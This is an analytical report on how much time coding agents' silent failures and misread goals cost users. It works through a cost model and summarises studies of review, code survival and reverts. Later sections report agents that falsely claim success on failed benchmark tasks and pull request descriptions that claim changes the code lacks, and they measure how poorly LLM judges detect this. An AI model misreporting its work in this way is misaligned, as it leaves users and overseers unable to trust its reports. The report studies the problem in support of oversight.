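Accepting work without checking it is sometimes sensible, since people delegate to save effort. The interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* made the same point. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, most of them very experienced. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, yet 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones.

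Suppose a careful review takes five minutes longer than a glance, the agent's work contains a hidden error one time in ten, and a careful review finds half of these errors. Carefully reviewing 20 tasks then takes an extra 100 minutes and catches one error on average (20 × 0.1 × 0.5). The reviews are worth the time only if a missed error does more harm, on average, than losing 100 minutes. That is probably not the case for a throwaway script, but it may well be for a customer's bill.

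The one-in-ten error rate is the weak point, because users have to estimate it from experience. If the agent is really wrong one time in five and the user notices half of its errors, it will seem to be wrong one time in ten. The true break-even point is then an error that loses the user 50 minutes, because 20 reviews catch two errors, but the user will keep skipping reviews when an error would lose them 75 minutes. Silent failures thus distort users' judgement of when to check for them. Low stakes limit the harm this does but don't remove the problem.

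The calculation also assumes that the person who skips the check is the one who loses time to the error. An employee who passes on an unread analysis under their own name saves the five minutes, while a colleague loses the 100 minutes.

Some checks also take longer than others. Reading the agent's code for the orders page might take fifteen minutes, while opening the page and looking for a "next" button takes seconds. Opening the page is the better way to find out whether the agent misread the request. Even someone who never reads code can compare the result with what they had in mind. This works less well when the result is a number, such as a monthly sales total, because the user has to pick a month and add up its sales by hand to check it.

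### How far planted defects stand in for misread goals

The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* resemble misread requests. Some amount to misreading one word, such as taking "overlap" to include classes that only touch, or "current" to mean whichever status the log lists first. The wrong code passed the checks that came with it, and the output showed no sign of a problem. To find the error, participants had to start from the requirement and work out what it implied, as users must when an agent has pursued the wrong goal.

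Participants in the experiment had a brief that stated the requirements, and they could reopen it at any time. A developer who types "add pagination" has no such document, so another reviewer would have nothing to compare the page with. But the developer is better placed than the participants were to notice a misread goal. The participants had read about somebody else's gym or studio a few minutes earlier, while the developer on the memes page knew what they wanted and asked about the missing pages in the next message. Where the result is in plain view, the experiment probably overstates how often people would miss a misread goal of their own. Where the result is a total or a ranking, the 39% may be a fair guide or even a generous one, because the participants knew they were in a study, knew the checks were incomplete, and expected problems by the second round.

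Users may check more carefully when the stakes are higher. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and so didn't seem to deserve much effort. The same person might look harder at a bill going to a real customer. Dissanayake and colleagues add that short Python functions don't capture the scale of real projects, where reviewing is harder because there is far more code to read.

The experiment varied the code and the checks, but not what the agent said about them. Participants who accepted faulty code might have trusted the passing checks, the look of the code or the agent's description of it, and the results don't show which. This matters when an agent has pursued the wrong goal, because the wording of its report may be the developer's first chance to notice that it misread the task.

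## Why a plausible wrong result costs more than a visible failure

### The cost of one task

When an agent stops with an error message, the user knows at once that something needs fixing. When it reports success, the user has to spend time finding out whether the work is right, and loses more time later if the check misses an error. Five quantities determine the total time lost. The values below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

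| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Time to review finished work | 10 minutes |
| p | Chance that the work is wrong | 0.2 |
| d | Chance that the review catches a wrong result | 0.5 |
| r | Time to redo the work if the error comes out at once | 15 minutes |
| L | Time lost if the error comes out later | 240 minutes |

A plausible wrong result takes much more work to fix than a visible failure because someone has to trace the problem back to the task, repair whatever it affected, and then redo the work.

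Suppose all of an agent's failures are silent. The user reviews every task, which takes v. The work is wrong with probability p. The review then either catches the error (probability d, cost r) or misses it (probability 1 − d, cost L). The average cost per task is

v + p[dr + (1 − d)L] = 10 + 0.2 × (7.5 + 120) = 35.5 minutes.

Now suppose the same agent is wrong just as often, but every failure is visible. The user redoes the failed tasks without reviewing them and reviews only the others. The average cost is

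(1 − p)v + pr = 8 + 3 = 11 minutes.

The difference is 24.5 minutes. Two of those minutes go to reviewing work that an error message would have ruled out, and the other 22.5 come from errors that the review missed. The 11-minute figure is also high, because a user who was sure that every failure would be visible could skip the reviews and spend an average of 3 minutes per task.

An agent that fails silently would have to be wrong on less than about 0.8% of tasks to take as little of the user's time as one that fails visibly on 20% of them. The type of failure can also determine whether delegating is worthwhile. If the user could do the task by hand in 30 minutes, delegating it to the agent with visible failures saves 19 minutes per task, while delegating it to the one with silent failures wastes 5.5 minutes.

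The result depends heavily on the inputs, as the next table shows.

| Change to the illustrative values | Silent failures (minutes per task) | Visible failures (minutes per task) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 11.0 |
| Reviews catch 39% of errors, as in the experiment with planted defects | 40.5 | 11.0 |
| The agent is wrong in 5% of tasks | 16.4 | 10.3 |
| A late discovery costs 60 minutes | 17.5 | 11.0 |
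| A one-minute look catches 95% of errors | 6.3 | 3.8 |

The last row roughly describes the orders page, and the first is closer to a monthly sales total, so a misread goal can do a little damage or a lot.

### When a longer review pays

A longer review is worthwhile if it catches enough additional errors. Each error it catches costs r instead of L, so raising d by some amount x saves px(L − r) minutes per task on average. If the longer review takes m extra minutes, it pays when

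x ≥ m / [p(L − r)].

With the illustrative values, p(L − r) is 0.2 × 225, or 45 minutes. Five more minutes of review therefore save time overall only if they raise the chance of catching an error by at least 11 percentage points. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% would lose half a minute per task, and raising it from 50% to 70% would save four minutes. A one-minute check needs to add only about 2 points.

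As agents get better, extra review time must catch a larger share of their errors to be worthwhile. If the agent is wrong in 5% of tasks, the same five extra minutes must raise the share of errors caught by 44 percentage points, which few reviews could do. Approving work after a one-minute glance that catches nothing would then take an expected 1 + 0.05 × 240, or 13 minutes per task, compared with 16.4 minutes for a ten-minute review that catches half the errors. With these values, the ten-minute review takes less time overall only if the agent is wrong more than 8% of the time.

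### What the model leaves out

The model treats L as one number, but late errors vary widely. L also grows when people build on the mistake. If a developer adds a spreadsheet export and a weekly email to a page with the wrong monthly total, all three need correcting, and someone may already have ordered stock using the figures. How long an error lasts therefore matters, and the next section covers it.

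A plausible wrong result can also damage trust. After finding one, a user might spend five extra minutes checking each of the next 20 tasks, or 100 minutes in total. A colleague or customer who received the work may also trust the user less.

The model also assumes that every warning is justified. Suppose the agent wrongly reports a problem in a quarter of its correct work, and each false alarm takes 15 minutes to clear up. This adds an average of 3 minutes per task, so visible failures still take much less time than silent ones. The greater danger is that the user stops reading the warnings and misses real failures.

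The agent that builds infinite scroll has no error to report, so for wrong-goal work the 24.5 minutes is better understood as the most time that could be saved by making the misreading easy to see.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Pull requests provide some evidence about these costs, because each has a written description, a set of code changes and a recorded outcome. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents in public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (roughly, bookmarks).

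The researchers scored each pull request's description on three signals: whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. A description that claims new tests when no test file has changed would score badly. They chose the cut-off for a serious mismatch using 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. In that sample, 74% of the flagged pull requests were real mismatches, and these made up 55% of all the real mismatches.

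The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Of 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, 45.4% described changes that the code did not contain, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished text.

| | Description fits the code | Serious mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 22,841 | 406 |
| Accepted | 80.0% | 28.3% |
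| Average time to merge, if accepted | 16.0 hours | 55.8 hours |
| Average number of reviews | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Average number of comments | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The gap in acceptance is large, but Copilot accounts for much of it. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and people accepted only 3.4% of those. For the other four agents, the acceptance rate works out to about 62% with a mismatch and 83% without one. Some of the mismatched pull requests may also have been visibly unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). A reviewer who closes a request like that isn't necessarily reacting to a misleading description.

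The merge times come from only 115 accepted pull requests, and OpenAI's Codex is the only agent for which the difference is statistically significant (38.6 hours against 5.7). Gong and colleagues report that mismatches were still associated with lower acceptance and slower merging after they controlled for agent, task type and change size. They estimate the waste at around 40 hours per pull request, but that is elapsed time. The mismatched requests received fewer reviews and comments, so they probably spent most of those hours waiting, and much less working time was lost.

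In the model, the 291 mismatched pull requests that people rejected are mostly errors caught early, at cost r. Some of the 115 that they merged might later cost L, but the study doesn't follow them after the merge. It also tests action claims, so a pull request that says it "adds pagination" but contains working infinite scroll would probably score well, because the right files changed and the wording suits a new feature.

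### Fast merges and thin reviews

Other studies of public projects suggest that people spend little time on agents' pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from each of the five agents it examined merged faster on average than those written by people, although requests from four of the agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that agents may get smaller, better-defined tasks. The faster merges are evidence against the idea that agents' work always slows review.

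A fast merge can also mean that nobody checked. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that half of Codex's pull requests were closed or merged within 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, and that 82.6% were merged. A minute is too short for a careful review, though some developers may have read the code before opening the request.

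Watanabe and colleagues also found that reviewers responded sooner to descriptions with headings and lists. They note that the changes behind those descriptions may have been easier or better. If the layout itself led to faster responses, it would reduce v whether or not the description was true.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on a company's own code comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study uses a mid-sized software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

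The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute part of this increase to wider changes at the company, and their main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

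| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. With twice the load, an approval without comment probably means a shorter reading, though it could still follow a careful one. A shorter reading means a lower v and probably a lower d.

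Careful review also became slower. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments. They went through no more rounds of revision, so the extra time doesn't seem to come from fixing more faults. Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company kept up mainly by sending fewer pull requests through careful review.

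He and colleagues found no sign that developers had to undo or repair more merged work, as they should have if the thinner reviews had let many more errors through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who opened AI-labelled pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely than others to open a bug fix in the same project within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier in general, and the remaining difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance. The share of pull requests eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as roughly flat.

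This is the best evidence against the illustrative values, at least for software. With p at 0.2 and d at 0.5, one task in ten would end in a late discovery, and a company that merged thousands of such changes should have noticed. Perhaps the agents were wrong much less often, the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or late errors in this company's code were easy to fix. If p was below 8%, then under the model its reviewers were right to approve so much without comment.

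However, reverts and quick fixes reflect only the errors that someone noticed within days or weeks. Infinite scroll that works perfectly leads to neither unless a customer complains and someone acts on it. He and colleagues say that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that the company's label for AI-authored work may favour safer changes. Bug-fix pull requests also grew faster than the total, by a factor of 2.6 compared with 1.8, and the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out problems that emerge more slowly.

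Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be writing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when contributors are suitably weighted, so the people who use AI most may be people whose work gets less review anyway.

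### Experienced developers and the time they thought they saved

None of these studies compares the time a task takes with and without AI, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did so in a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

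The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Checking and correcting the AI's work caused part of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most of them reported making major changes to its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. On a two-hour task that is about 11 minutes, close to the ten minutes assumed for v. Becker and colleagues also found evidence for four other causes, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them.

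Late discovery probably explains almost none of it, because these projects had strict standards and merged changes rarely contained mistakes. In the model's terms, d was high and few errors incurred L. The trial therefore suggests that reviewing and redoing an agent's work can use up the time it saves, even when the reviewer catches nearly every error.

The models in the trial are now old, and later results look better, though they don't rule out zero effect. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the newcomers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

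METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but there is no reliable measurement to replace it.

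The developers were off by 39 percentage points about time they had just spent on work they knew well. This error matters apart from the slowdown, because users who estimate v, r and L from memory to decide how carefully to review an agent's work may be no more accurate.

### Workslop

The best-known figures on the cost of plausible but poor AI work also rely on respondents' memory. In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States about "workslop". 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* quotes their definition of it as content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

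*Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 41% of respondents in the survey could recall a specific piece of workslop that had affected their work. Each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with (The Next Web, *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*). From these times and the workers' self-reported salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month per employee and, as Fortune (2025) reports, over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000.

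The two sums are consistent only if the $186 applies just to workers who received workslop. If 4,100 of the 10,000 employees lose $186 a month, the total is about $9.2 million a year. If all 10,000 lose that much, it is about $22 million. The average loss across the whole workforce is therefore about $76 a month.

Much of that time might have been lost anyway. Liebscher, who presents the research in AB magazine, says the two hours is about 20 minutes more than it would have taken if the sender hadn't used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes as the cost of AI reduces the $9.2 million to about $1.6 million. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) also points out that employees produced poor memos and slides long before AI.

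The method has other weaknesses. Respondents had to recall an incident and estimate how long it took, and a memorable incident is likely to be a bad one. METR (2026), reporting on its own survey, says the most severe problem with surveys is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Recipients also had to guess whether AI had produced the work. Because workslop is by definition bad work, the survey can't show how much time good AI work saved.

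BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells workplace coaching, and its chief executive, Robichaux, co-wrote the 2026 article, which blames workslop on management. A BetterUp infographic about the findings ends by advertising the company's platform as the solution. This doesn't make the figures false, and Stanford researchers took part, but it's a reason to want an independent survey before relying on them.

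Even taken at face value, the two hours is less than the 240 minutes assumed for L. If L is 116 minutes, silent failures take up 23.1 minutes per task in the model, still about twice as much time as visible ones. Extending the review by five minutes would then be worthwhile only if it raised d by at least 25 percentage points, instead of 11.

When a colleague has to sort out the error, L may be close to zero for the employee who sent the work on, while catching the error would mean 15 minutes of rework. By the formula, no review is then worth doing for that employee. This may be one reason 53% of respondents admitted to sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful or low in effort or quality. Niederhoffer and colleagues say, however, that the main reason people gave was being stretched too thin.

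Sending bad work also damages the sender's reputation. According to BetterUp, 42% of recipients considered the sender less trustworthy afterwards, and about half considered them less creative, capable and reliable. The $186 does not include this damage. Public errors can be worse for the sender. Lockey and Gillespie describe how the consulting firm Deloitte Australia formally apologised for AI-generated errors in a report that the federal government had paid A$440,000 for. But a sender who expects to lose the equivalent of an hour for each error that slips through still has too little reason to check. Five extra minutes of review would be worth the sender's time only if they raised d by at least 56 percentage points, which is impossible if the review already catches half the errors.

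## How long wrong results go unnoticed

### From delivery to repair

The harm an error does depends partly on how long it spreads before someone notices it. Suppose that on 1 March an agent delivers a page showing a shop's monthly sales total, which wrongly includes cancelled orders. Nobody opens the page until 31 March, when a manager reads the total and accepts it. On 30 April an accountant notices that the total doesn't match the bank statements, and on 5 May a developer corrects it.

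The error took 60 days to discover and another 5 to repair. Nobody looked at the page for the first 30 days, so a manager who read more carefully could have shortened only the 30 days after that.

Software projects are a good place to study these delays because their histories record every change. But the histories show only when a line of code appeared and when it changed, 65 days apart in this example, not when the accountant noticed the error or whether the manager looked. Most figures in this section therefore measure the time from delivery to repair, or to an unrelated change that happened to remove the error.

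### Issues that stay in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through project histories. It analysed 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects. Each commit carried an explicit trace of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, such as the tool's account name or a line crediting it as co-author.

For each commit, they checked the changed files before and after the change with static analysis tools, which search code for known kinds of problem without running it. They counted a problem as introduced by the commit if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. They then ran the same tools on the project's latest version and looked for the same problem in the same surrounding code.

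They found 484,366 introduced issues and could follow 464,900 of them.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still in the latest code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 105,364 | 22.7% |

The share of issues that remain is about the same for those under three months old as for those over nine months old. If developers kept finding and fixing issues at a steady rate, fewer of the old ones would remain. Perhaps they remove most issues early and leave the rest alone. But the age groups contain different commits, probably from different versions of the tools, so the table doesn't show how one set of issues changes over time.

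Some surviving issues may have been noticed and left alone. Code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it, account for 89.3% of the total, and a maintainer may well see an unused variable and decide it isn't worth a commit. Correctness issues, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist, make up 6.0%, and security issues 4.7%. The 22.7% covers all three kinds.

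An issue can also disappear without anyone having found it, because Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved if a developer deletes or rewrites the whole file. When two of them checked 99 issues by hand, 85.9% were real problems and the pipeline had the right survival label for 84.8%. They didn't compare agents' code with people's, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so we can't tell from the 22.7% figure whether agents' mistakes last longer than people's.

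The most common code smell, found in 41,374 places, was new code that handled errors too broadly, typically by catching every kind of error in the same way. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a routine that reads a file of stored data and ignores any error, so a user whose file is damaged gets no message. Code like this can hide later failures that would otherwise be visible.

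### Hours, weeks and more than a year

Liu and colleagues also describe individual issues, including how long some of them lasted.

| Project and agent | What the agent introduced | How long it stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ArchiveBox, Claude Code | The routine that hides all errors | Hours |
| Stirling-PDF, Claude | An unused variable | One day |
| librealsense, Copilot | A named constant that nobody had defined | Over three weeks |
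| data-formulator, Copilot | A database query open to malicious input | Several weeks |
| Firecrawl, Devin | A call that uses an undefined variable | 42 days |
| A Brave search tool, Devin | A web request with no time limit | Since December 2024, and still there in 2026 |

Automated tools seem to have prompted both of the quick repairs. The title of the ArchiveBox fix refers to review comments from "cubic-dev-ai", and the title of the Stirling-PDF fix mentions a linting error, which is a problem flagged by a static analysis tool.

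The Firecrawl bug was much worse than an unused variable. While undoing an accidental change to how the program handled its cache, Devin left a call that used a variable named "cache" that didn't exist. That part of the program would have stopped with an error, but only when someone ran it. Liu and colleagues don't report when anyone first hit the error, so discovery took at most 42 days. The bug may have gone unnoticed for nearly all of that time, or the maintainer may have known about it for weeks and had other priorities.

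The Copilot query disappeared when the maintainer refactored the code, and the history alone doesn't show whether the danger prompted the change. The Devin request will do no harm until the search service stops responding, at which point the program may wait forever. An error like that can last more than a year without anyone having overlooked anything. The researchers picked these six cases as illustrations, so little can be inferred from them about typical delays.

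### Functions that vanish after three days

A second way to study delays is to measure how soon developers remove code an agent wrote. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. They extracted the names of new functions and classes from changes in TypeScript, Python and Go and recorded when a later commit removed them.

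| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New functions and classes | 7,338 | 8,089 |
| Later removed | 7.33% | 4.10% |
| Median time to removal | 3 days | 34 days |

The medians cover only the symbols that someone removed, roughly 540 of the agents' and 330 of people's. More than 92% of the agents' symbols stayed, and any errors that nobody found would be among them, so three days isn't a reliable estimate of how long it typically takes to discover an agent's mistake.

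Early removal could mean that developers correct errors quickly. If an agent writes a function that applies a discount twice, and a developer notices and deletes it within a few days, the error does little damage. On this reading, removal after three days is better than removal after 34.

It could also be churn, meaning code that people write and replace in the ordinary course of work, without any error. Pham and Ghaleb favour this kind of explanation. Documentation and tests are among the agents' most common tasks but not among people's, and they change quickly in any project. In their example, a pull request on documentation for Microsoft's Azure software added a function, which another pull request removed two days later.

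Telling corrections from churn would require reading the commits that removed the code and checking whether the replacement behaves differently. If a developer replaces the discount function with one that applies the discount once, that is a correction, but if the same calculation turns up in another file under a new name, it is churn. Pham and Ghaleb don't make this comparison, and they couldn't with their method, which finds symbols by matching patterns in the text.

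### The same code, measured differently

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found evidence of the opposite in *Will It Survive?*, which uses the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. They tracked 648,959 lines, excluding documentation, from 2,794 merged pull requests until a later commit changed them or 2025 ended, and compared agents' lines with people's lines in the same projects.

Rahman and colleagues' main result is a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), meaning that at any given moment, an agent's line that nobody has changed yet is 17% less likely to change than a person's. Of the commits that did change agents' lines, 35.6% were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for people's lines. They stress that a change doesn't imply a defect, since developers also edit code to add features.

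The 0.83 figure weights every pull request equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, the difference is no longer statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues show why this matters with an invented project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

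The same team later tested how far such choices decide the answer by running 88 versions of the analysis (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). In nearly all of them, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted about as long as people's code or longer. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the choices. In comparisons across projects, the team found that Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 versions when the analysis treated each line as independent evidence, but in only 3 when it accounted for the fact that a single commit often changes many lines of one project together.

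Bug fixes are better evidence of wrong results than code changes in general, but they're harder to count. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller that found agents' code was changed about as often as people's but received more corrective changes, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how they classified each commit's purpose. Keyword searches, a common method, agreed poorly with human labels. A search for "auth", as in authentication, also matches the "Co-authored-by" line that credits an agent.

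### Low revert and defect rates

If agents delivered many wrong results that people later discovered, developers should have to undo agents' work more often than people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared revert rates, the share of commits that a later commit undoes, for three agents and for people working in the same projects.

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | People's commits reverted |
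|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands does worse because people use it more in new projects, where they make more experimental commits. Their archive lacks many recent commits, some of which must be reverts. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison as long as the gaps affect agents and people equally. The gaps would affect agents more if agents' errors took longer to find, because more of the reverts of their commits would then fall in the missing period.

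*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* looks for defects directly. It compares 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same projects and periods, using a method called SZZ. SZZ finds commits whose messages contain a word such as "bug" or "fix", then identifies the earlier commit that last changed the same lines as the source of the defect. In each of four stages of the projects' use of agents, agents' pull requests contained such a source commit less often than people's did. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stage, and it was tiny.

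In an earlier evaluation of the version of SZZ used here, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced bugs, and it found 67% of the commits that had. Such errors tend to make any two groups look more alike. Still, this result agrees with the revert rates for Claude Code and Aider, and with He and colleagues' finding that when a company doubled its output, it did not revert more of it.

Like the company's figures, revert rates and SZZ count only errors that somebody has found. A revert rate is roughly the share of work that is wrong, times the share of errors that people find, times the share of found errors that they revert. If people get 4% of commits wrong, their colleagues find 80% of the errors, and they revert half of those, the revert rate is 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.6%. If an agent gets 5.5% wrong but people find only 40% of its errors and again revert half, the rate is 0.055 ×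 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.1%. These inputs are invented, but they reproduce Claude Code's figures even though the agent is wrong more often than the people around it.

Counting reverts can also overstate the number of wrong results, because developers sometimes revert code that has nothing wrong with it while redesigning a program. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) leaves reverts out of its main measures for this reason.

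The pessimistic reading is right only if people miss agents' errors much more often than they miss each other's. This is hard to believe for crashes, which users notice whoever wrote the code. It's easier to believe for plausible wrong results, especially where agents' work gets less thorough review. These studies are therefore decent evidence that agents don't fill projects with crash-causing bugs, but weak evidence about errors that go unnoticed.

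### Why a misread goal may surface later than a bug

None of these studies measures how long misread goals go unnoticed. Most couldn't, because static analysis tools detect violations of general rules, and infinite scroll doesn't violate any. The rest of this section is inferred from how people find errors.

A misread goal goes unnoticed until someone who knows what the requester wanted looks closely enough at the result. By contrast, a developer can find a bug that crashes a program from the error message alone, without knowing anything about the original request.

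Suppose 50 people open the shop's orders page each day, and each has a 2% chance of reporting a crash. The chance of at least one report each day is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, so the developers will usually hear about it within two days. Suppose instead that the sales total is wrong and only the accountant can recognise the error. The accountant checks the total by hand once a quarter and has an even chance of spotting the error each time. Finding the error then takes two checks, or six months, on average, and it has a 1 in 16 chance of going unnoticed for a full year.

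The accountant may also become less likely to notice the error over time. The person who asked for the total may forget the details or leave the company, and new employees may learn what "sales" means from the page. If a developer writes a test to protect the existing total, the test will fail when someone corrects the total. A later agent probably won't help, since the agents that Wang and colleagues tested rarely noticed their own earlier failures.

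A little evidence supports this. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* cites a study by Tambon and colleagues of 333 bugs in Python code written by language models. The two most common kinds were misinterpreting the request and missing corner cases. Developers in a survey rated these the hardest and slowest to find and fix. But the survey recorded opinions rather than measuring delays, and the models included Codex and CodeGen, which are far older than today's agents.

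Some misread goals are noticed faster than almost any bug. The one on the memes page lasted a single message, while the Firecrawl bug lasted 42 days. The delay probably depends less on the kind of error than on whether the requester looks at the result and can judge it at a glance. Misread goals may therefore fall into two groups, those that last minutes and those that last months. If so, the average delay would not be typical of either group.

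Researchers could test this by showing people the work that agents delivered to them a year ago, alongside their original requests, and asking whether it does what they wanted. Each misreading they recognised for the first time would have gone unnoticed for at least a year. The count would probably be too low, because someone who wanted page buttons but got a scrolling list may no longer remember wanting the buttons after using the list for a year.

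## Whether automated checks can catch a false report of success

An error can last for months when nobody has a reason to look for it, but software can check every completed run. Companies usually have a second language model, the judge, read the agent's trajectory and decide whether it succeeded. Advani tested how well judges recognise false success and whether simpler programs do better.

### Labelling false success

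Advani's main data are 9,876 customer-service runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, by agents from eight model families including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent handled a simulated customer's request, such as a refund or a flight change, and the benchmark compared the final state of the environment with the correct one. The two differed in 1,730 runs.

Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the closing message. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase like "has been processed" and none like "unable to process", an honest failure if the reverse was true, and ambiguous if the message contained both kinds or neither. This produced 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

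False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani suspects that this discourages false claims, but treats the idea as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain of that kind and had few false successes (15). The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. False successes made up 6.2% of all runs.

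The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database field, so Advani could label these runs without interpreting prose. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. He left out two agent designs that never reported failure and runs that ended without a status. Including the first group would have raised the share, and including the second would have lowered it. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

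The tau2-bench labels don't separate cases where the agent reported an action it never took from cases where it took the wrong action and reported it accurately. Comparing the report with the log of tool calls can catch the first kind of failure but may miss the second.

### What the judges went by

Advani gave five judges about 300 of the tau2-bench runs, split roughly equally between real successes, false successes and honest failures. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and rated its own confidence in that verdict. He scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

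| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
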